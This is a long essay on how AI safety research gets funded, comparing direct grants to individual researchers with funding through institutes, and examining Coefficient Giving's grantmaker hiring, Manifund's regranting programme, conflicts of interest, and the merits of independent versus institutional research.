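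Martinez-Miera (2025) notes in *Monitoring* that the idea also covers checks made before any money changes hands, which makes it relevant to choosing grantees. Suppose 60 donors each want to put $2,000 towards the researcher's year. If each spent 20 hours on the decision, they would spend 1,200 hours on one researcher. In practice they would give without checking or not give at all. A grantmaker working for all 60 would need 20 hours, and the donors could share the cost.

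This saving disappears when there is only one donor (m = 1), because K + D can't be lower than K. Diamond's argument therefore doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving, which still spends mostly one couple's money, would fund institutes instead of individuals. Coefficient needs a different reason, either that its own hours are scarcer than the institutes' hours or that the institutes are better at choosing researchers. Diamond's argument works much better for thousands of AI company employees who have money to give and full-time jobs.

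A more serious difference is that donors are never repaid. Savers who know nothing about a bank's loans still notice when their money doesn't come back, but donors have no such warning when an institute chooses its researchers badly. A bad institute can therefore continue for years as long as donors like its reports. An institute's staff also don't profit from choosing well. Donors have to pay someone to examine the research itself or rely on reputation, so D is probably much larger for a research institute than for a bank.

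Spreading money across many researchers makes the overall result depend less on luck. But researchers at one institute often share ideas about what will work, and could all be wrong together. Diamond similarly concedes that real loans tend to go bad at the same time.

### Whether the field is short of grantmakers

Jay K was commenting on a 2026 post by Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog. Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually stay in an account for another year.

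Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that a third of his time at Coefficient went on work other than making grants, such as advising grantees. On that basis, a grantmaker working 1,800 hours a year has about 1,200 for grants. Spending 20 hours on each grant, they could make 60 a year, which would move $2.5 million at the Long-Term Future Fund's average of $42,000. Spending 60 hours on each, they could make 20, which would move $40 million at an average of $2 million. To move $30 million in grants of $42,000, they would have to make more than 700, spending under two hours on each. Muehlhauser's estimate is therefore plausible only for someone who mainly makes large grants, and most large grants go to organisations.

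Coefficient used to welcome smaller requests. In 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research, in grants ranging from credits for using AI models to seed money for new organisations (*A Call for AI Safety Research*). Muehlhauser's governance team has since closed its own open call so it could spend more time creating grantees. Its staff identify a gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, then recruit a founder and help them get started. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient advertised for people to do this recruiting full time.

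Muehlhauser acknowledged that this "active" grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications or renewing grants, so in the short run each grantmaker can move less money. The hope is that some of the new organisations will grow enough to take large renewals later. Hazell's example is MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to do alignment research. It began in 2019 as a student side project with a $250,000 grant from Coefficient and a first cohort of five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people. MATS is a hand-picked success, though Hazell said that many of the best examples were too sensitive to publish.

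Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted the whole account. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including MATS and METR, which tests how capable AI models are. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars in grants. Alexander argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, and that the fund may be doing harm if judging grants is too hard for temporary evaluators. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful if it was also true that Coefficient was short of grantmakers and good organisations were short of money.

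Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may be trying to rely less on Coefficient. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess it every few months. It may be waiting in Coefficient's queue. Its extra projects may be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's bar. He wasn't familiar with many of the fund's latest grantees, but said that Coefficient was happy to fund many of them and had private information that made him doubt some others. The fund's evaluators mostly respond to applications, whereas he expected the new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations.

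The reply answers Alexander's either-or argument, since temporary evaluators could do useful work on applications while Coefficient does something slower. It also weakens the original claim, because more staff would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reviews but wouldn't help an organisation whose next project falls below the bar or one that wants money from someone else. Muehlhauser didn't say how many organisations fell into each group. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which reason applied to each applicant, which would take little effort and help the fund's evaluators decide where to give.

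Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant people are those who could join the field if funded.

Abramovitch's numbers also undermine the argument that funders must use institutes because they lack time. At 20 hours each, assessing 28 people takes 560 hours a year, less than half of the 1,200 hours a grantmaker might have. On paper, today's grantmakers could assess everyone in the field individually, including the many company employees who don't need grants. They would have to give up most of their other work, and rejected applicants would use up much of the time left. But the shortage Coefficient describes seems to come mainly from its plans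 to expand the field, not from the field's current size.

Coefficient also seems to have had difficulty hiring grantmakers. Muehlhauser extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. According to a rejection email that an applicant later posted, Coefficient eventually received more than 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. Muehlhauser had explained that Coefficient keeps a high hiring bar partly because managers have little time to supervise new staff. Several commenters asked why it didn't hire slightly weaker candidates or investigate grants less thoroughly. Hazell told one of them his impression was that AI safety funders had already become less rigorous over the previous year.

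The outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund thought that spending billions of dollars well was limited more often by a shortage of people who notice important ideas that others have overlooked, and act on them, than by "evaluator hours". The fund relied on part-time managers partly because full-time grantmaking leaves little room to develop such ideas. The lead did accept that making a large number of small grants requires dedicated staff. The lead had just decided to stop running the fund, but this view fits Muehlhauser's account, since he wants new staff mainly for their ideas about which organisations should exist.

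### Judging the project and the person separately

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, proposes a way to spend fewer hours judging grants. Kim, who is developing a course for AI safety grantmakers, argues that a normal application combines three jobs: working out what the field needs, designing a project to meet that need, and showing that the applicant can run it. Few people are good at all three. She suggests that specialists choose and design projects, then publish the plans and invite people to apply to carry them out. Grantmakers would then only have to judge whether an applicant could run a plan they already wanted to fund.

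Parts of this already exist. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for ideas, even if the author doesn't want to run the project. It then helps find a leader and a funder. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, is trying to make designing such projects a full-time job.

Suppose a grantmaker spends eight of the 20 hours judging the project and 12 judging the person. If ten researchers apply to work on parts of one plan, the grantmaker can judge the plan once for all ten, and each grant takes just under 13 hours instead of 20. A funder saves time in much the same way when it judges a research institute's programme once and the institute then hires people to work on it.

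The saving depends on several people working from one plan, or on one plan leading to a large project. For a single $120,000 grant, a $10,000 payment for the proposal would cost more than the hours it saved are worth. The method also suits a company scorecard better than open-ended research. If the main reason to fund a researcher is their hunch about how models conceal things, a grantmaker can't assess the project without assessing the researcher.

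A commenter on Kim's article, damc4, wanted to avoid the prediction by paying for good work once it is finished. Finished research is much easier to judge than a proposal. But researchers would first have to find a year's living costs, so this approach would mainly suit people with savings or an employer.

### Room for the money

Donations from AI company staff could make the hours spent judging each grant matter much more. Anthropic's IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which makes its co-founders' pledges worth about $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company matches gifts of shares by its 5,300 employees, but many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

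These donors are unlikely to assess many researchers themselves. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), the political theorist Rob Reich said that wealthy people in Silicon Valley tend to want to give effectively, spend the money while they are alive, and avoid employing a large staff. He thought they could usually have only two of these, unless they gave large sums to organisations such as Coefficient that choose grants for many donors. A donor without a large staff has an obvious reason to prefer funding one large institute to funding 100 unknown individuals.

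If the co-founders gave away 10% of the pledged money each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year. In grants of $120,000, that would fund more than 9,000 researchers. If each grant took 20 hours to assess, the work would require about 155 grantmakers, several times as many as the field has. If the same money went out in grants of $20 million that each took 200 hours to assess, about ten grantmakers would be enough.

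The amounts are very uncertain. Reich noted that wealthy people have historically given away only 1% to 1.5% a year, and that new donors may leave money in donor-advised funds while they decide how to use it. If the co-founders gave 1% a year, AI safety's share in this example would be about $110 million, which existing funders could probably handle.

At the higher figure, it would be hard to find enough researchers to pay. An extra 9,000 would be more than six times Abramovitch's estimate of the whole field. Making fewer, larger grants doesn't solve this, because the institutes have to hire from the same small pool. Kim thinks no philanthropic field this young, and with so little capacity to absorb funding, has successfully handled so much new money.

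New institutes can raise that capacity if they bring in people from elsewhere. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose goal is to have 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten. A grantmaker would struggle to judge that many applicants with no record in AI safety. Tsimerman can judge mathematicians much better, though he will still need people who can tell whether their work makes AI safer.

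Coefficient Giving is trying to create more organisations through Project Tailwind. It describes "top talent" as the bottleneck, and its staff are using talent scouts and a reward for successful referrals to find founders. The first grants start at $200,000 and last nine to 18 months, and the next, of up to $20 million, last 18 to 36 months. Coefficient will consider $20 million to more than $200 million for strong teams. Individuals can apply for the first grants without a legal entity, but they need one, or a fiscal sponsor, for the next stage.

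Paying in stages helps Coefficient judge unknown founders, because it can see what they do with the first grant before deciding on a bigger one. A founder who makes quick progress can ask for more after three months. But even the smallest grant is larger than the researcher's $120,000, and Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether active grantmaking will work. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, thought the field had plenty of money and too few strong applicants, so the value of hiring more grantmakers depended on whether active grantmaking works. He had seen no evidence strong enough to settle that. Coefficient says it has had strong success so far, but it hasn't published how many of the organisations it started have failed.

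The success of the larger grants will depend partly on hiring. An organisation that spends $20 million over three years needs about 22 people if each costs $300,000 a year, including computing and office space. Ten such organisations would need 220, roughly one for every six people Abramovitch counted in the field. If they recruit mostly from existing institutes, much of the new money could go on higher salaries for the same researchers.

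## Trusting someone else to choose the researchers

An established institute hiring another researcher faces the same difficulty as a grantmaker reading a stranger's proposal. Both want to know whether the applicant is capable, will report their findings honestly, and will still be working on the problem months later. A proposal is weak evidence of this because applicants write it to get funding.

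### What a funder can learn about a stranger

Even experienced researchers disagree about which proposals are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals from one to five against a shared rubric. They estimated that two researchers would prefer the same proposal from a pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% once the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the team counted only preferences the researchers held with strong confidence. Claude wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike, and harder to rank, than real applications.

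Results are also slow to settle the argument. A paper on detecting deception can collect citations for years before anyone learns whether its method works on a model that is trying hard to deceive.

Funders therefore look closely at the person, and earlier work is the most direct evidence. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund listed reasons for turning people down. Perhaps the most common was mediocre results from an earlier grant. One applicant had produced no results, not even negative ones, and hadn't explained why. When a proposal fell outside the managers' expertise, the manager looked for a referee. One referee, a respected scientist, said that a supposedly new line of research was already common in the field.

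When an applicant has no track record, funders can rely on someone else's judgement. If the applicant has finished MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, a funder knows that the programme's staff selected them and that a mentor then watched them work. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and admission is nearly as competitive as at Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Funders can use membership of a known group in a similar way. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and doing alignment work for a living isn't enough.

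These signals could matter more than the proposal for the researcher with the $120,000 budget. If they have completed MATS and their mentor will talk to the funder, they have a large advantage over an equally good physicist who learned the subject alone.

People who know an applicant may know things the applicant would leave out of a proposal. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers found credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts among people whose applications sounded promising. They rarely published such findings, partly because doing so would discourage good applicants. When a new donor finds an appealing project without funding, several funders may therefore have already rejected it for good reason, a problem economists call adverse selection. Some donors told one of the managers that they had backed projects quickly because they felt sure the fund would do so anyway,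 but the fund had already rejected several of those projects.

Caution can also delay projects that would have gone fine. The same writer was still looking into one applicant's history when another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks, and none of the writer's worries came true.

A founder of Manifund, the regranting platform, replied that funding early projects was like investing in new companies, where one Facebook pays for 99 failures. If one project in 100 is worth 1,000 points, four do 100 points of harm each, and the rest achieve nothing, funding them all gains 600 points. If two are worth 1,000 points each and three do 1,000 points of harm each, funding them all loses 1,000. The founder guessed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. That is probably true of a year of research on deception in language models, where the most likely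 bad outcome is a wasted $120,000. The assumption is riskier for work on dangerous pathogens, or for a public campaign that could put people off the whole subject.

### Checking the person who checks

A donor who can't judge researchers can give the money to an intermediary who can, but then has to judge the intermediary. Delegation still helps if the intermediary is easier to judge than the researchers. This is often the case, because an intermediary has made many decisions that the donor can inspect, while a new applicant may have no record to inspect.

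In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka advises donors who know none of the platform's evaluators to allow about 10 hours to read their work, watch their debates and decide whom to trust. He estimates that judging the projects directly would take closer to 50. In those 10 hours, a donor learns how well an evaluator argues, but not whether the evaluator's past choices turned out well.

Some organisations do this checking for donors. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds, looked at six evaluators and grantmakers, spending an average of about 10 researcher-days on each, much of it on planning and correspondence. Its report, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), concluded that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. The report criticised the fund's slow replies and its managers' thin records of their reasoning, but still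 recommended the fund, partly because Giving What We Can knew of no clearly better option for donors worried about global catastrophes.

This assessment covered how the managers worked and could show little about whether the research they funded made AI safer. It also became dated. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) reports that Giving What We Can had last assessed the fund in 2023 and planned to do so again, but the fund closed the year after that report. Donors who relied on the recommendation were also trusting Giving What We Can, which few of them had time to investigate.

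### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund's regranting programme is the easiest example of delegation to individuals to study, because it publishes its grants and the regrantors' reasons for them. It took the idea from the Future Fund, the foundation attached to the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. According to Manifund's *What happened to impact markets*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested the programme and introduced the first donor.

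A donor gives money to Manifund's charity and either names the regrantors, who choose which projects to fund, or lets the staff pick them. In the first round, in 2023, Manifund had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. The anonymous main donor nominated those with $400,000, and the staff picked those with $50,000. By the 2025 round, each budget was at least $100,000. A regrantor finds a project, sometimes before it has applied for funding anywhere, decides alone whether to fund it, and writes a public explanation. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal and charitable. They can veto it, but Manifund says they expect to defer to the regrantor in most cases.

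Manifund (2025) asks large donors for an extra 5% to cover its costs, and looks for regrantors who can spend at least five hours a month on the work. It prefers people who aren't already grantmakers, reasoning that professionals could find money for their favourite projects anyway. Many of the 2025 regrantors had received Manifund grants. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, runs Apollo Research, which Manifund's regrantors supported in 2023.

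By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,400. Between April 2025 and June 2026, the regrantors made 146 grants worth $2 million, and eight projects received more than half of that. The largest recipient, with $365,000, was Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world might handle superintelligent AI. Grants that were clearly for one person were much smaller, such as $38,000 for career support and $32,000 for a three-month move into safety research. A researcher who needs $120,000 would probably have to persuade three or four regrantors.

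### Did the early grants pay for the rest?

In its appeal for the next round, Manifund (2026) argued that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its main example is Timaeus, which received its first funding in August 2023, when four regrantors gave it $143,000 for a planned six-month project on how a model's internal structure develops during training. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

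Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the $143,000 would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised in 2023. At that multiple, the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund counts as its whole regranting budget to date.

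The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Half of the founding team came from Timaeus, so 20% may be too low. But Resolution's founders also include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. He could probably have raised a large sum without Timaeus. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reported that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing targets. Manifund's calculation also leaves out dilution, which reduces early investors' stake when a start-up sells new shares to raise more money. Timaeus or its successor raised money in each of the next three years.

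| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus deserves half the credit | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus deserves a tenth of the credit | $3.8 million |
| Only the guaranteed $108 million counts | $5.15 million |
| Later funders take 20% in each of three years | $3.9 million |

Three of the four alternatives fall short of $5.2 million, the third only narrowly. All of them measure fundraising, not safety. Coefficient's grant is evidence that its staff expect good work from Resolution, which has just started.

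The first grant may also have changed less than the comparison with a start-up implies. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said the grant let the team start months earlier than they otherwise would have. Timaeus might well have existed without Manifund, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later that autumn. But Manifund thinks its regrantors' public comments helped Timaeus get that second grant, which is plausible if evaluators rely on people they know.

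Two smaller cases are better evidence for paying individuals. In 2023 Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when two regrantors gave him $25,000 for another six. He used it to release a software library that interpretability researchers now use widely, and later became the model transparency lead at the UK AI Security Institute. Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, wasn't sure whether to ask AI companies to let him run experiments there, so an application form would not have found him. The regrantor Joel Becker thought his hesitation was absurd and paid $7,200 for five weeks of his time. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

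Manifund chose these examples, though. It had Claude rank its past grants and presented six of the top eight as its biggest successes, leaving out more than 300 others. Nobody has shown what the Long-Term Future Fund would have achieved with the same money, or how the projects that Manifund's regrantors passed over turned out. Someone could at least attempt the second comparison, because many applicants post their requests publicly on Manifund's site.

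Manifund wants to increase the budgets of regrantors who choose well, but it is hard to identify them from a handful of successes. Each regrantor has made about 15 grants on average. Suppose an ordinary regrantor has a 2% chance of finding a great success with each grant, and an excellent one has a 4% chance. After 15 grants, 26% of the ordinary regrantors and 46% of the excellent ones will have found at least one. A donor who rewarded only regrantors with a great success would miss more than half of the excellent ones and often reward ordinary ones. The Timaeus grant also took three years to look like a great success.

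Manifund has a better argument for part-time regrantors, which doesn't depend on Timaeus. It expects that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because most experts know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. This suggests giving many people small budgets, since a regrantor's choices will probably get worse as the budget grows.

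### Choosing from one's own circle

Manifund advises regrantors to make "local" grants, within networks that larger funders can't see. It says it would rather see Evan Hubinger, a regrantor who mentors at MATS, fund his own mentees than fund MATS, because the mentees have less money and are less visible. In May 2026 Neel Nanda, a regrantor who works at Google DeepMind, gave $19,000 to a project whose title includes "MATS" and his first name. If he mentored the work, he knew far better than a stranger whether it was worth continuing, but he had no equivalent knowledge of people he had never taught.

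The usual protection against conflicts of interest is disclosure. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and publicly noted that her employer was working with it on new projects. Manifund lets regrantors fund projects they are involved in, after a stricter check, but generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries.

Disclosure didn't prevent an argument in 2023 about Manifund's choice of regrantors. A commenter objected that one of its founders had given a $50,000 budget to his partner, who had no record as a grantmaker. The founder replied that they were by then married, that she worked for Manifund, that both of them held budgets to test the website, and that the main donor knew. She had been uncomfortable with the idea too, and agreed that no other funder would have hired her to make grants. The commenter's worry was reasonable. About a month later, the founder's partner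 was one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus, and that grant became the example Manifund is proudest of.

Stricter rules could exclude the people who best understand a project. An early draft of the Long-Term Future Fund's conflict-of-interest policy told managers to withdraw from decisions about partners and close relatives, but only to disclose that an applicant was a housemate or close friend. One commenter thought managers should also withdraw from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. The manager who had drafted the policy answered that usually only one or two people at the fund understood a given project, that they were the most likely to know the applicant, and that the grant probably wouldn't happen if they withdrew. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) took a similar view in the public summary of its own policy. Many of its staff had close ties to the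 communities it funded, and it described those ties as a source of both useful knowledge and conflicts.

No funder seems to have published a comparison of its grants to friends with its grants to strangers, so outsiders can't tell how much favouritism there is.

Applicants whom no regrantor knows are easier to overlook. When Manifund launched the programme, a commenter complained that the regrantors seemed to include nobody from Africa or Latin America. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded, which suggests that recruiting from more countries helps only if the new people know different researchers. Manifund accepted that its first group came mostly from the San Francisco area. Grants have since gone somewhat further afield, including $150,000 to a research group in Sydney and $5,000 to an organisation in Germany. Strangers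 can also post requests on the site, but a regrantor then has to do the checking that a friend's recommendation would have saved. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for his own research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows.

### A small community that checks itself

References are most useful when they come from people who form their opinions independently. Transformer's article on insularity questions whether AI safety has enough such people. Funders, researchers and company staff often share offices, friends and homes in a few cities, and the article describes an intellectual bubble where "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". One disputed case is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers internally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed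 the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academics complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods.

The article also gives the other side. Hobbhahn said that publishing through even the fastest conferences takes about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Universities have cliques and couples too, and peer review in computer science is in poor shape, with some reviewers having ChatGPT do their reviews. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled their conflicts in good faith. The article discloses that Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes from a publication within the same funding network, and the main funder evidently tolerates it.

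This makes agreement among several funders weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that any particular grant was a mistake. Forethought's $365,000 came from five regrantors, all in February 2026. One of them, Ethan Perez, wrote that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research. He is well placed to judge its value, but five people who read the same work and can see each other's comments aren't making five independent judgments. Rejections can be linked too. If MATS mentors, regrantors and Coefficient's staff all doubt an unusual approach to deception for the same reason, a researcher rejected by all three has received only one independent judgment.

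Grantmakers also tend to have similar careers. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, used LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies to look up the AI safety grantmaking staff of five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. The search found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Six people had worked for mainstream charities, one of them for a decade in a senior fundraising job. The rest had learned grantmaking inside the effective altruism movement, had no earlier grantmaking experience, or worked on other causes.

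All five funders had turned down the Center for AI Policy, which closed for lack of money, so the author had a grievance against them. The census also deliberately left out at least one experienced person, a Longview grantmaker who had spent ten years making nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation but didn't work on AI. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected the center even though one of the fund's managers had been on the center's staff until a month earlier.

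The author wanted funders to score applications against published criteria, as the author had done for five years in competitions for homelessness funding. An assessor of homelessness projects can count the people who found housing, but research proposals are harder to score. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers using a rubric hardly agreed until they talked to each other. One Long-Term Future Fund manager defended the lack of fixed criteria by saying that the fund deliberately brought together people with different principles, but that doesn't answer the author's complaint that rejected applicants learned almost nothing about what to change.

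The census raises a more serious problem, which is that AI safety grantmakers can make grants for years without getting better at it. They rarely find out which of their choices were good, whereas someone who funds malaria prevention can watch cases fall. Hiring from the Carnegie Corporation wouldn't solve that, though it might bring in people with different habits and friends.

### Whose record it is

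When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund stepped down in 2026, the outgoing lead decided not to give the new team the name donors had known for nine years, because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Under the old name, the new team would have started with a reputation, good or bad, that it hadn't earned. A new name meant that donors would have to judge the team on its own grants. Similarly, the outgoing managers kept control of most of the remaining money because donors had trusted them with it.

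If the lead is right, a recommendation of a fund or an institute goes out of date as its staff leave. Giving What We Can's 2023 endorsement was about the people choosing grants at the time. An institute with an excellent hiring record may owe it to one research director, who could leave next year. Trust can also outlast an institute's name. Timaeus's name was replaced by Resolution's, but its head of research moved across, so a funder who had trusted his judgement could reasonably go on doing so.

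Institutions can keep some of this knowledge if they write it down. A new manager can then look up which applicants failed to deliver, which referees were too generous and why an odd-looking grant went ahead. The Long-Term Future Fund was weak here, judging by Giving What We Can's criticism of how it recorded its reasoning. The outgoing lead plans to advise the new fund and so pass on some of the old managers' knowledge.

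Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI runs for three years, and the people who choose the researchers could change in that time. Investors in private funds often protect themselves with a "key person" clause, which lets them stop paying in if named managers leave. A funder could ask an institute for a similar clause, making later instalments depend on the research director staying or the funder approving a successor.

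## Working alone compared with working in an institute

An institute can be good at choosing researchers without making any of them better. Suppose the researcher with the $120,000 budget could spend the coming year studying deception from home on a direct grant, or take a job on the same project at a research institute. The institute would add colleagues and someone who looks at the work every week. Most of the evidence on how much this helps comes from people describing their own careers.

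### The argument for colleagues

In 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn argued at length for institutes and said the field needed more of them, though he admitted that a new founder would be expected to hold this view. Apollo's hiring round had attracted many more reasonably qualified applicants than it could hire. He guessed that the field had two to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one included those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor.

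Many people without a place applied for grants to work alone, which Hobbhahn called "a temporary solution for a small subset of people". He thought almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. Women seemed less willing than men to him, though he had only anecdotal evidence. He believed engineers at technology companies would leave for a job at a safety organisation but not for independent research. If he was right, a funder that offers only direct grants will mostly get applications from young people with few commitments.

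A researcher at FAR.AI was more concerned with training. This researcher wrote in early 2023 that people who couldn't get a full-time job usually became independent by default, and doubted that many of them would become good senior researchers, based on an intuition that "no other field has junior people independently working without clear structures and supervision". A junior researcher working alone may take three months to notice that an experiment won't distinguish between two explanations, which an experienced colleague could point out in the second week. An independent researcher in London, a few months into the work, similarly found that ideas developed slowly and that it was hard to know whether to stick with one or try another.

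The FAR.AI researcher also thought that failing outside an institution does more damage to a career, because a mediocre PhD still ends with a title, while a couple of unproductive years alone are hard to explain on a CV.

In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and makes grants as a Manifund regrantor, responded to a proposal to fund bright young people for three years with little evaluation. He wrote that even with much more money to give away, he wasn't sure "no questions asked" stipends of one to three years were the right use of it. He worried that recipients would lack mentors, useful feedback and, where needed, access to the most advanced models.

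All three writers worked in organisations of the kind they recommended, and none compared the work of people inside such organisations with the work of people outside them. Hobbhahn's point about who applies seems the strongest, because it would hold even if supervision didn't improve anyone's research.

### The argument for independence

John Wentworth chose to work alone instead. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and received his first grant about a year later. He is the contented researcher described earlier, who had an income of $90,000 and whose grant applications took a day. He also set his own research agenda.

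Wentworth's case for working alone depends on alignment being an immature field, in which, he wrote, "we don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems". A chemist can tell a student whether they ran a reaction properly because chemists agree on what that means. Without such agreement, a supervisor mostly passes on one way of seeing the problem, which may be wrong. A researcher without a supervisor is freer to bring in ideas from other fields, as Wentworth did from systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. But he has to spend much of his time explaining his reasoning to people who don't share it. He publishes most of his work on a public forum, where strangers can criticise it.

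A commenter defending independent work against the FAR.AI researcher mentioned Einstein, who had no academic post when he published his most famous papers in 1905. A funder can infer little about the next applicant from Einstein's success, and the commenter accepted that most people working independently would produce nothing useful. Funding them may still be a good bet for a funder who cares mainly about rare successes. But the argument applies much better to someone inventing a theory of agency than to the deception researcher. Lie detection in language models now has published methods and models to test them on, so a more experienced colleague could correct many of the researcher's mistakes.

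Independence also suits some people for practical reasons. One alignment researcher couldn't join an organisation without moving to another city. He studied and blogged in his spare time for more than a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund rejected his first application with advice on what was missing. Someone passed the application on, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. He never had a gap in his employment, so his approach is about the safest way to find out whether independent research suits someone.

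rmoehn, the researcher in southern Japan who left the field when funding ran out, had less luck. He gave two explanations. His results weren't obviously good enough to persuade his backer to continue, and he hadn't built strong relationships with people who could have vouched for him to the two funds that turned him down. He also knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely. In an institute, a manager would have seen his unfinished work and could have written him a reference. It might also have let him go, since he himself thought the results fell short. He later worked with Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor, so the field lost a researcher but kept the person.

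### When a group is better than its members

Someone asked the Long-Term Future Fund whether three people who each fell just short of its standard would do better to apply as a research group. One of the fund's evaluators, giving a personal view, thought this unlikely unless the group offered something specific, such as better mentors or evidence that the members kept each other on track. The evaluator agreed that working alone "kinda sucks in a variety of ways", but guessed that in practice the fund slightly favoured individuals.

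An organisation doesn't always give a researcher useful feedback or relief from administration. Coordinal Research, a start-up that tried to automate safety research, raised $125,000 in 2025 and lost two co-founders in four months. Its remaining founder rarely showed the software to anyone, and when a friend tried it in February 2026, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. Nobody had told the founder early on that the product was too complicated, and running the company had created a lot of administrative work. The founder closed the company that spring and wondered whether "no org at all would have been better", with independent funding and a "mild affiliation" somewhere.

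People with direct grants can also find their own colleagues. *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes a project that a grantee ran with four mentees in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The weekly meetings continued after the project ended, and two of the mentees became co-authors of a paper. The funder supervised him much more lightly, and he wrote the update mainly because Manifund "nudged" him.

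Another independent researcher left a job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, in early 2026 to study Wentworth's ideas full time. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth give them about a week's work. The researcher has no employer but may get more of a senior researcher's attention than many employees do. However, the arrangement depends on Wentworth's goodwill, and the researcher was still waiting to hear from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

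### What has changed since 2023

Hobbhahn expected more organisations to ease the shortage of places. The field has since gained many organisations, but more people are also training for it. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimated that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish research training programmes in 2026. That is more than the 1,400 full-time workers Abramovitch counted in the whole field. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* wrote that organisations can afford to appoint only the top 1% of applicants.

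Supervisors are probably scarcer than desks. Suppose a senior researcher spends two hours a week on each junior one, including reading their work. Supervising five people for 46 weeks then takes 460 hours, about a quarter of a working year. At that rate, supervising 2,000 newcomers would take 400 senior researchers. Żurek lists senior mentors among the things the field lacks. Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that many fairly junior people would make good mentors if given the chance. That may be true of people with management experience, but relying on junior mentors is riskier if the main benefit of supervision is research judgement.

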